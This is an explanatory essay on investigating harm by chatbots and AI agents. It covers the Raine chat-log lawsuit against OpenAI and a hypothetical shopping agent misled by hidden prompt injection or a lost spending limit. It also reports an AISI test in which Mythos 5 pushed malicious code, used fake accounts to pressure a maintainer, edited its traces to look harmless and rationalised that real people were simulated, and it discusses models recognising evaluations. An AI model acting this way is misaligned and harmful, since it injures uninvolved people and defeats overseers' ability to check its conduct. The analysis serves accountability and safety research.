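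The 100 referrals OpenAI cites would cover little more than a quarter of the 377 flagged messages, even if each had answered a different one. The same reply could also have contained both a referral and something dangerous.

According to the complaint, flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025. Adam's use of ChatGPT grew from under an hour a day to about 3.7 hours by March, which could explain much of the rise. If he used it for an hour a day in December and as much in April as in March, flagged messages per hour of use roughly doubled.

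The family presents the scores as a record of what OpenAI's systems detected at the time. But OpenAI also offers its moderation tool to outside developers, so lawyers could have produced similar scores by running the chats through it after Adam's death. Scores calculated that late would show only that OpenAI's software could have issued a warning in December 2024. Even if the scores were stored at the time and show that the software did issue one, they don't prove that any employee saw it.

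On the day he died, Adam uploaded a photograph directly related to his plan. According to the complaint, it scored 0% for self-harm risk. If that is right, the safeguard failed badly, but the score also weakens the family's claim that OpenAI's systems detected the danger throughout, at least for that image.

### The rules behind the replies

The family alleges that ChatGPT replied as it did because OpenAI had weakened its rules on suicide. OpenAI published the later versions of these rules in its Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave.

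| Date | Rule, as quoted in the complaint | What the family says it meant |
|---|---|---|
| From July 2022 | Refuse content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts acts of self-harm" | ChatGPT had to refuse any discussion of suicide |
| 8 May 2024 | Let users "feel heard and understood", encourage them to seek support, and do not "change or quit the conversation" | ChatGPT had to keep talking no matter what |
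| 12 February 2025 | "Take extra care in risky situations" and never quit the conversation, but do not "encourage or enable self-harm" | OpenAI no longer prohibited the subject |

The quotations are stronger evidence than the family's interpretation of them. A teenager who wrote that life felt meaningless was not obviously promoting, encouraging or depicting self-harm, so the 2022 rule may not have required a refusal. The family has a better argument about the instruction not to quit, because a chatbot should end some conversations after directing the user to help.

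Adam began using ChatGPT regularly four months after the 2024 change, so his log cannot show what that change did. It covers the weeks before and after the 2025 change. According to the complaint, his use rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 by April. But a teenager whose depression was getting worse might have used ChatGPT more even if its rules had not changed. Comparing many users' conversations from before and after 12 February would provide better evidence, but only OpenAI could do that.

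Publishing a new Model Spec also doesn't immediately change a model. Engineers have to train the model or edit its system instructions, so the family would need to show which version of GPT-4o, the model in the case, produced each reply. The complaint quotes OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o "skewed toward responses that were overly supportive but disingenuous". OpenAI was describing an update it released on 25 April 2025, two weeks after Adam died. Earlier versions may well have had the same fault, but this admission doesn't prove it.

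In August 2025 OpenAI acknowledged another possible cause, writing that parts of a model's safety training "may degrade" in long conversations. The complaint also includes test results published with a later model, GPT-5. GPT-4o scored 100% on self-harm instructions in single-prompt tests, but 73.5% in tests that used conversations. The conversation tests may also have contained harder questions, in which case length would explain only part of the drop.

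The family uses this admission against OpenAI but also calls it a distraction, alleging that ChatGPT often gave Adam no warning even in a first exchange. The full transcripts could help test both explanations. If long conversations were the main problem, the worst replies should come mostly near the end.

### OpenAI's reading of the log

OpenAI filed its answer on 25 November 2025. It argued that a "full reading of his chat history" showed ChatGPT had not caused Adam's death, Claims Journal reported. Adam had told ChatGPT that his suicidal thoughts began years before he used it, and that people he had asked for help had ignored him. OpenAI also argued that he had broken its terms of use and repeatedly disguised his intentions to get past the safeguards, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that Adam used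 ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

The complaint itself quotes Adam as saying he had been suicidal since he was about 11, which supports OpenAI's account of his history. That makes it harder to argue that ChatGPT was the only cause, but ChatGPT could still have contributed. Kaley G.M. won her case against Meta and Google under a test that allowed for other causes. Adam's statement that people had ignored him is weaker evidence, because the log contains only his side of those encounters.

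In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI accused the family of quoting "selective portions" of the chats. The amended complaint has an example in its opening pages, which quote the last exchange, in which ChatGPT wrote that it would not call Adam's wish to die "irrational or cowardly". The complaint doesn't mention until some thirty pages later that ChatGPT went on to write "before you lean into anything final" and "Let's just talk". Those words look like an attempt to delay him, but they don't make the reply adequate, and the family argues that the reply kept him talking instead of sending him to real help.

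OpenAI filed the transcripts under seal. In December 2025 it said the family had chosen to keep only some of them sealed, and that it would follow the court's decision on the rest. OpenAI has reason to want readers to see the context, but publishing the full transcripts would expose a dead teenager's most private messages.

In February 2026 a court joined twelve cases against OpenAI for shared pretrial work, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) lists Raine among them. At a hearing in July, plaintiffs' lawyers said the number of lawsuits could soon grow from about two dozen to 50 or more, according to Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026). MLex's *San Francisco judge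 approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reported that Judge Ethan Schulman was still appointing the plaintiffs' lead lawyers in August. A year after the Raines sued, their case was therefore still at an early stage, and their account of the log remained an allegation.

### Lawsuits by nine states

Florida's Attorney General sued OpenAI and Altman in June 2026, alleging that Altman personally directed ChatGPT's design and safety policies. In September a federal judge sent the case back to state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*).

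Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia followed on 14 October. In their complaints, the states mainly allege that OpenAI told the public, and parents in particular, that its products were safe when they were harmful. They also allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence, and that OpenAI collected children's data without proper consent. Iowa makes a separate claim about the testing of autonomous agents.

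*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) notes that the eight states share lawyers and that large passages of their complaints are identical. The complaints therefore shouldn't count as eight independent investigations. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections".

The states may need conversation logs less than the Raines do, because a claim about misleading safety statements doesn't necessarily require proof that a reply caused a death. Comparing OpenAI's test results and staff messages with what it told parents at the time could be more useful than the logs.

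In September 2025, before any of these states sued, the FTC sent orders about companion chatbots to seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta, Snap and Character.AI's developer. It asked how they generate replies, make money from engagement, test for harm to children before and after release, and use what people tell the chatbots. These questions cover much of the information missing from chat logs. But if the FTC takes as long as it did with its social media study, it will publish its findings in mid-2029.

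### Character.AI's records

Character.AI lets people chat with fictional characters. Megan Garcia sued its developer in Florida in 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself. Section 230 was a poor fit as a defence because the company's own software had written the replies. Character.AI instead argued that the First Amendment protected the replies and that product liability law doesn't apply to services or ideas, as the slides in *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) show.

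The judge let most of the Garcia case continue and treated the chatbot as a product, while OpenAI calls ChatGPT a service, according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). If a chatbot is a product, claimants can try to prove that its design was defective, which makes tests of the model and its safeguards directly relevant. The case didn't get that far in public because the parties agreed to settle in January 2026.

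Character.AI announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, which meant that a buyer might acquire its users' conversations. TechSpot reported in November that 42 attorneys general had objected to a sale of the chats. In early December, Character.AI announced that a bidder had won the platform at auction for more than $32 million, subject to court approval. The company said that user data would move with the service, except for the accounts and data of users under 18.

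Keeping children's chats out of the sale prevents a new owner from reading or exploiting them. But those chats may be the best evidence in a claim over harm to a child, and a bankrupt company has little money or reason to store them for years. Someone therefore also has to preserve them securely for any family that may need them.

### Running the conversation again

An expert could try to explain a reply by giving the model the same conversation again, but the result will often differ because the software chooses at random among likely words. Suppose a dangerous reply has a 3% chance of appearing at a certain point in a conversation. If a company repeats the exchange 20 times, there is a 54% chance that every reply will be safe. The company would need about 100 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one dangerous reply. The original log is still proof that the reply occurred, even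 if the model rarely repeats it.

A small failure rate also matters more to a heavy user. If each of 300 replies in a day had a 3% chance of being dangerous, the user would receive nine such replies on average.

OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, so the Raines' expert can't test it by entering Adam's messages in the app. If OpenAI still has the right version, the court could order it to run tests using the system instructions and saved memories from the months when Adam used ChatGPT. Changing only the instructions on suicide would show whether they affected the replies. If OpenAI had instead trained the model to follow those rules, the expert would also need a version from before that training.

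## Whether these processes can investigate harm done by AI agents

A chatbot can harm someone only through what the person reads and then does. An AI agent pursues a task over many steps using tools such as browsers, code or payment services, so it can spend money, send messages or delete files before anyone reads its output. Lawsuits and regulators' demands can target agents as easily as feeds, but they may reveal less because the records are spread across several companies and few laws require those companies to keep them.

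### Sixty cartons of paper cups

In a hypothetical case, the owner of a small bakery asks a shopping agent to reorder paper cups for under £200. The agent compares six suppliers' websites, signs in to one and buys 60 cartons for £4,300, which the owner has no right to return. One company sells the agent as an app, and another developed the AI model it runs on.

Several explanations are plausible. The model may have mistaken the price of one carton for the price of the whole order. The supplier's page may have contained text hidden from human visitors that instructed agents to buy in bulk, a trick known as prompt injection. The app company may have instructed the agent to prefer suppliers that pay commission. Or the £200 limit may have been lost during the task. A model can take in only so much text at once, so on a long task the software replaces earlier steps with a summary, a process known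 as compaction. If the summary left out the limit, every later step could look sensible.

| Question | Records that would help | Who probably holds them |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure: what did the agent do? | A log of each step, the order, the payment authorisation | App company, supplier, card company |
| Mechanism: why did it do that? | The model version, the instructions and summaries, the web pages as the agent received them, any reasoning the model wrote | App company, model developer |
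| Effect: what did it cost? | The invoice, the bakery's usual orders, the resale value of the spare cups | Owner, supplier |
| Knowledge: had anyone noticed the problem before? | Earlier complaints, refunds and test results | App company, model developer, card company |

Exposure is easier to prove here than with a feed, because a payment leaves matching records at independent companies. The mechanism is much harder to prove, because the supplier can change its page at any time and would have a strong reason to if the page had contained hidden instructions. Unless the app company saved the page as the agent received it, nobody may be able to check whether hidden instructions were the cause.

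If the owner sues only the app company, the model's developer is not a party to the case. Cen and colleagues note that courts protect non-parties more strongly against demands for evidence. This problem arises whenever a company buys its AI rather than building it. Each company can also blame another whose records the owner hasn't seen.

Replaying an agent's actions is harder than replaying a chatbot conversation because the tester can't keep placing real orders, so someone has to simulate the suppliers' websites. One early difference can also lead the agent to act very differently later. If the agent made 40 choices and would repeat each of them 98% of the time, only about 45% of replays would repeat all 40. The developer may also have replaced the model by the time the replay is run.

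The bakery lost at most £4,300, which wouldn't cover an expert's fee, let alone discovery against two technology companies. If the same fault had cost 5,000 customers that much each, the total would be £21.5 million, but none of them would know about the others. A regulator could order both companies to search for similar purchases, but only if something had prompted it to ask.

### Investigating without blame

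Automated driving is the nearest precedent, because a self-driving car also acts through a long series of small decisions. Its sensor and software records can let an investigator reconstruct the seconds before a crash. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates serious transport accidents to find their causes, not to decide who should pay. Federal law keeps the board's reports out of lawsuits for damages.

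This separation affects what people are willing to admit. Suppose an engineer at the app company knows that its summaries often drop spending limits. Telling a no-blame investigator helps prevent the next bad purchase, but telling the bakery's lawyers could lose the company its case. The investigator can also trace the cause to a company that nobody would think of suing, and a settlement can't end the investigation early. But the bakery's owner would get no money from the investigation, and the investigator could only recommend changes. A lawsuit could compensate her, and her lawyers could cross-examine the engineer. However, the court would probably ask whether the company had taken reasonable care, which is a narrower question than how to stop summaries dropping spending limits.

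An inquest has some of the same freedom, since it doesn't decide liability, but it requires a death. A car crash is also easier to investigate than the purchase of the cups in one practical way, because much of the evidence is in the car or with its manufacturer. An investigator of the purchase would need legal power over at least three companies, perhaps in three countries. No body with such powers over AI agents appears to exist.

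### An institute investigates its own test

Perhaps the most detailed public investigation of an agent's conduct comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests advanced AI models and was partly responsible for the incident it investigated. In July 2026 it set agents a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with access to the real internet and without the developers' usual safety filters. Some agents acted against real people who had nothing to do with the exercise. In the worst case, Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake accounts to pressure the maintainer who approves its changes. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

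According to AISI's *Incident Report*, published that August, its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test machine on 28 July and stopped all the runs within an hour. The conduct had started on 25 July. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the agents as they worked, so it was caught by general security monitoring. Staff reviewed all 122 runs and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of them. Mythos 5 accounted for 17, and one run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two.

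Investigators had an unusually good record of what the agents did, including complete transcripts and each model's full chain of thought, the text it writes while working out its next step. They could compare these with the traces on GitHub, which hosted the software project. When someone publicly questioned the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless, so anyone who saw only the edited version might have been misled. AISI and GitHub later removed what the agent had left behind, which was sensible for security but would have destroyed evidence if nobody had kept a copy.

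A run's own transcript was not always enough to explain it. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same exercise, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. An investigator who read only a later agent's transcript would see it using accounts it had not created, which the earlier agent's messages explain.

AISI acknowledged that it had contributed in several ways. It had allowed internet access so that agents could download tools, and had not reconsidered the risk quickly enough as models improved. It had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions wrongly implied that the task couldn't be solved within the rules. This mistake can't be the whole explanation, because agents also broke the rules in runs with correct instructions.

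### Changing the facts

To study the mechanism, the institute replayed the worst run from a point just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team edited the compaction summary that the model would have received at that point. They added facts indicating, in up to 16 ways, that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise and that the agent was on the real internet. The team then let the model continue for up to 50 turns, while another system generated realistic website replies so that nothing reached the real sites. In separate runs, they asked the model directly about the maintainer.

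The team ran 225 replays for each model, 25 at each of nine levels, from no added facts to all 16. With about four added facts, Mythos 5 would usually answer that an attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. But even with all 16, it continued the attack in every replay. When the team also added a section with an instruction not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 replays.

This result matters for AISI's responsibility as well as the model's. Extra facts about the victim changed what Mythos 5 wrote but not what it did, while an explicit prohibition usually stopped it. The original task had no such prohibition, so a clear one might have prevented the attack. However, a general rule at the start of a long task may work less well than a blunt warning just before the act. With only 25 replays, the warning's true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 31%.

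The summaries in the original run called real people "personas" and described parts of the environment as simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues replaced this wording with neutral language in all their replay experiments. Mythos 5 still attacked, so the wording wasn't necessary for an attack, but the experiments don't rule out that it made the July attack more likely.

The count of attacks is also fairly broad, since it includes replays in which the model only prepared for an attack. Another Anthropic model, Opus 5, classified the replays. Researchers often use one model to sort another's output, because reading thousands of transcripts by hand would take a long time. In a lawsuit, the other side would want to check a sample.

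The team then built 100 simulated hacking exercises and ran eight models through them several times to test whether the July conduct was a one-off. This table shows the share of runs in which each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise, and the main reason in its chain of thought when it did not.

| Model | Attempted delivery | Main reason for stopping |
|---|---|---|
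| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |

GPT-5.5 never attempted delivery, but the last column shows that this was mostly because something was in its way, so it might behave worse in an easier setting. A company that reported only the percentages to a regulator would leave out the reason to worry about that model.

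### What the logs say about motive

In August AISI said it could not be certain when the agent "understood it was taking real world action". Two months later, Järviniemi and colleagues gave a partial answer. They think Mythos 5 engaged in "motivated reasoning", meaning that its reasoning tended to reach whatever conclusion would let it continue with the task.

Their main evidence is a list of 15 bad arguments that models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 cited a file in the project written for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers have such files. In 12%, it cited dates in 2026 as a sign that the environment was synthetic, but the year really was 2026. Every bad argument the team found favored the view that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. Mythos 5 also gave more of these arguments than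 less capable Anthropic models did, so a lack of ability probably doesn't explain them.

This is reasonable evidence that the answers are biased, but weaker evidence of what produced the attack. The arguments came from replies to questions in a replay, and a model asked for an explanation may construct one that played no part in its conduct. The team says a preliminary look at the chain of thought found similar patterns. Models mentioned possible harm to real people or systems in only 11–57% of the replays in which they attacked, depending on the model. Many of the other replays contained no justification to examine.

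The results also depended on how the question was worded. When asked whether an attack would harm a real person, six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked despite answering yes. Only three showed a clear gap between their answers and their conduct when the question was whether the maintainer was real. A lawyer could therefore get a more or less damaging result by choosing which question to ask.

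The larger difficulty, which Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge, is that both the chain of thought and the answers come from the model under investigation, and there is no clear way to verify either. They suspect that training rewarded reasoning that helped complete tasks, whether or not it was true, but they could not test this because they had no access to the training records. Litigants might obtain those records through discovery, and a no-blame investigator with legal powers could demand them.

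Courts may not need to determine the model's motive. A model can't pay damages, and a claimant would be more interested in what the companies and the institute knew about the risk. The missing prohibition, the open internet connection and earlier test results are all relevant to that question and can be traced through ordinary documents.

### Anthropic's assessment

Anthropic published its own findings on 23 October 2026, the same day as AISI. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine runs, out of 43 with Mythos 5, in which the model's unsanctioned actions affected real people and organisations. AISI's total was ten because it included a run with an OpenAI model. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reported that Anthropic called the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty".

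The two assessments are not fully independent, because both groups used the same transcripts and discussed their findings as they worked. Their agreement that Mythos 5 behaved worst is therefore somewhat weaker evidence than it would be if the groups had had no contact.

XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes a dispute over whether newer Anthropic models did better because training improved them or because they had become better at noticing a test. AISI says its evidence can't separate the two explanations. In its simulated exercises, Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test, which checks whether a model behaves as intended, in only 2% of runs. The newer Anthropic models raised it much more often. Anthropic has an obvious interest in the explanation that it fixed the problem.

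Replays in general are becoming less reliable because models can recognise them as simulations. The institute left GPT-6 Astra out of its main replay results because the model so often did this. In the 100 exercises, GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that the results from its tools were fabricated. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 43% of Anthropic's audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, internal signals linked awareness of a test to a choice the model made. The figures for three earlier models were 32–36%. A company that replays a harmful purchase could therefore see its agent behave well only because the agent recognised the replay.

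Anthropic also has evidence from interpretability research, which examines the activity inside a model rather than the text it writes. AISI's account doesn't use this kind of evidence. In a general assessment of Mythos 5, Anthropic says that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions for a user, and that its interpretability analyses indicate "it is aware that these actions are transgressive". If the same were true of the July attack, the bad arguments about simulated people would look more like excuses than mistakes. But the statement is about Anthropic's own tests and doesn't establish what happened in AISI's. It is clearer evidence of what Anthropic knew about its model.

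Searching the records can be as hard as interpreting them. Anthropic had already disclosed three other incidents in which its models gained access to outsiders' systems during tests that were supposed to have no internet connection. It found those incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the scan missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January. Staff noticed the omission only in August, while gathering material for an outside investigator.

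The company then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. An automated first stage picked out 9.2 million, and Claude, Anthropic's own model, reviewed them and found no further cases as serious. A person reading one transcript a minute would need about 77 working years to review the 9.2 million, so most of the review had to be automated. An outside investigator might still prefer to use a different developer's model, or at least to add some known incidents to the transcripts and check whether Claude finds them. AISI has also searched its own past tests, covering about 40,000 transcripts by August, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

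### What companies must report and keep

AISI and Anthropic published their findings voluntarily, but reporting laws are meant to work even when a company would rather not disclose what it found. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) summarises the American reporting deadlines, and National Law Review has described the amendment that delayed part of the EU's AI Act.

| Law | Applies from | Main duty after an incident, or to keep records |
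|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Report critical safety incidents within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Undergo independent audits every year, from 2028 |
| EU AI Act, most powerful general-purpose models | August 2025 | Document serious incidents and report them without undue delay |
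| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | December 2027 or August 2028 | Report serious incidents, usually within 15 days, and keep logs for at least six months |

Probably no row in the table would cover the purchase of the cups. SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, not to the app companies that build agents on top of them. It defines a critical safety incident mostly as an event that causes death or injury, or harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or over $1 billion in damage. The EU's high-risk category covers uses such as recruitment and credit decisions, and a shopping agent is unlikely to qualify.

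Even the July attack might not have counted under SB 53, because nobody died or was injured. The law covers some deception by a model that causes no injury, but only when the model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Mythos 5 aimed its deception at a stranger. The people most likely to learn from such an incident, including other developers and the maintainers of public software, would then have depended on AISI choosing to disclose it.

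SB 53 also exempts companies' reports to California from the state's public records law. This may encourage candour, but it means that outsiders usually can't compare a report with other evidence. TikTok's wrong answers to Ofcom show that even a simple report to a regulator needs checking.

The Illinois audits could cover matters that nobody has reported. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes them as the first that any state has required of large frontier developers. An annual audit can check whether a company keeps usable records and takes complaints seriously, but it is not designed to determine why an agent made a particular purchase.

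The larger gap is in preserving evidence. The three state laws create no general duty to keep logs of what an agent did. The EU's six-month minimum for high-risk systems is an improvement, but Anthropic found its January incident in August, when a company that kept logs only for the legal minimum might already have deleted the transcript. After a serious incident, the EU law also bars the provider of a high-risk system from changing it in ways that could affect a later evaluation of the causes before telling the authorities. Once it applies, this rule will partly address the problem of models changing before anyone can test them.

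### Logs, identifiers and outside investigators

A useful agent log would record the model version, the instructions, every summary, and each request the agent sent and reply it received, with times. In the bakery's case, that would be enough to show whether the £200 limit was missing from a summary or the agent had read a web page containing an instruction to ignore the limit. The company could also give an outsider a digital fingerprint of each log on the day the log was made. The fingerprint would not reveal the log's contents, but if the log were later changed, its fingerprint would no longer match.

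The privacy objection is serious, because an agent's logs can contain a person's emails, address, bank details and medical appointments in one place. A six-month store of such logs would attract thieves, and lawyers in unrelated cases would ask for it. One compromise is to delete ordinary logs quickly but freeze them when someone complains, much as Ofcom's preservation notices freeze a dead child's data. That would protect the bakery's owner, who would notice the cups within days, but it wouldn't have helped with Anthropic's January incident, which nobody noticed for seven months.

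The cost of keeping logs depends mainly on what they include. In another invented example, a company runs ten million agent tasks a day and pays $20 per terabyte a month for storage. If each task produces one megabyte of text, six months of logs would total about 1,830 terabytes and cost roughly $37,000 a month. If the company also saves screenshots and each task takes 50 megabytes, the cost rises to about $1.8 million a month. A company of that size can afford to store text, but text alone could omit something that was visible only in an image.

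An agent identifier would be a code attached to an agent's requests so that websites can see which company is responsible for the agent. The supplier could then match its own records to the app company's log. Identification matters even more for people who never chose to deal with an agent. Anthropic cites a real case in which a maintainer of the software library matplotlib rejected an autonomous agent's contribution, and the agent published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind. Someone in his position can't complain to whoever is running the agent, or sue them, without knowing who they are.

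Identifiers would be weakest against the conduct in AISI's test, where the agent created false identities and used an anonymity network. A label that the agent could drop or replace would have achieved little. The company that hosts an agent would have to attach the label outside the agent's control, and people who run agents on their own computers could still leave it off. Permanent identifiers would also make it easier to track an agent's user across sites. A code that changes with each task, and that only the app company can trace to a customer, would reduce that risk.

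Companies also worry that investigators will expose their instructions, training methods and security weaknesses. The arrangement between AISI and Anthropic is a practical answer, because it let only a few researchers at each organisation read the complete transcripts, while a larger group worked from versions with sensitive details removed. A court could do much the same with a protective order.

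METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, is the closest thing to an independent investigator so far. AISI is giving it the transcripts of the July attack for a separate review. For Anthropic's own four incidents, the company signed an agreement that lets METR see transcripts from outside the incident period and speak to employees, who may share confidential information. This is wider access than most claimants get after years of discovery. An outside review of the July attack is particularly valuable because AISI investigated a test that it had designed and failed to watch closely. AISI's reports were frank about those failings, but it declined interview requests, according to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, so journalists could not question its staff about them.

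METR has this access because Anthropic agreed to it, initially for eight weeks, and both sides must consent to any extension. Anthropic could veto publication of an earlier METR review of one of its risk reports, or remove any passage from it (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions. A company with more to hide could have used the veto or never invited METR. A public investigation body would need the power to demand logs from every company involved, to order their preservation on the first day and to publish without permission. It would be expensive, because it would need engineers who could otherwise work for the companies it investigates. To justify the cost, it would probably have to concentrate on deaths, large losses and faults that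 affect many people, so those with smaller losses, like the bakery, would still have to ask the company for a refund.
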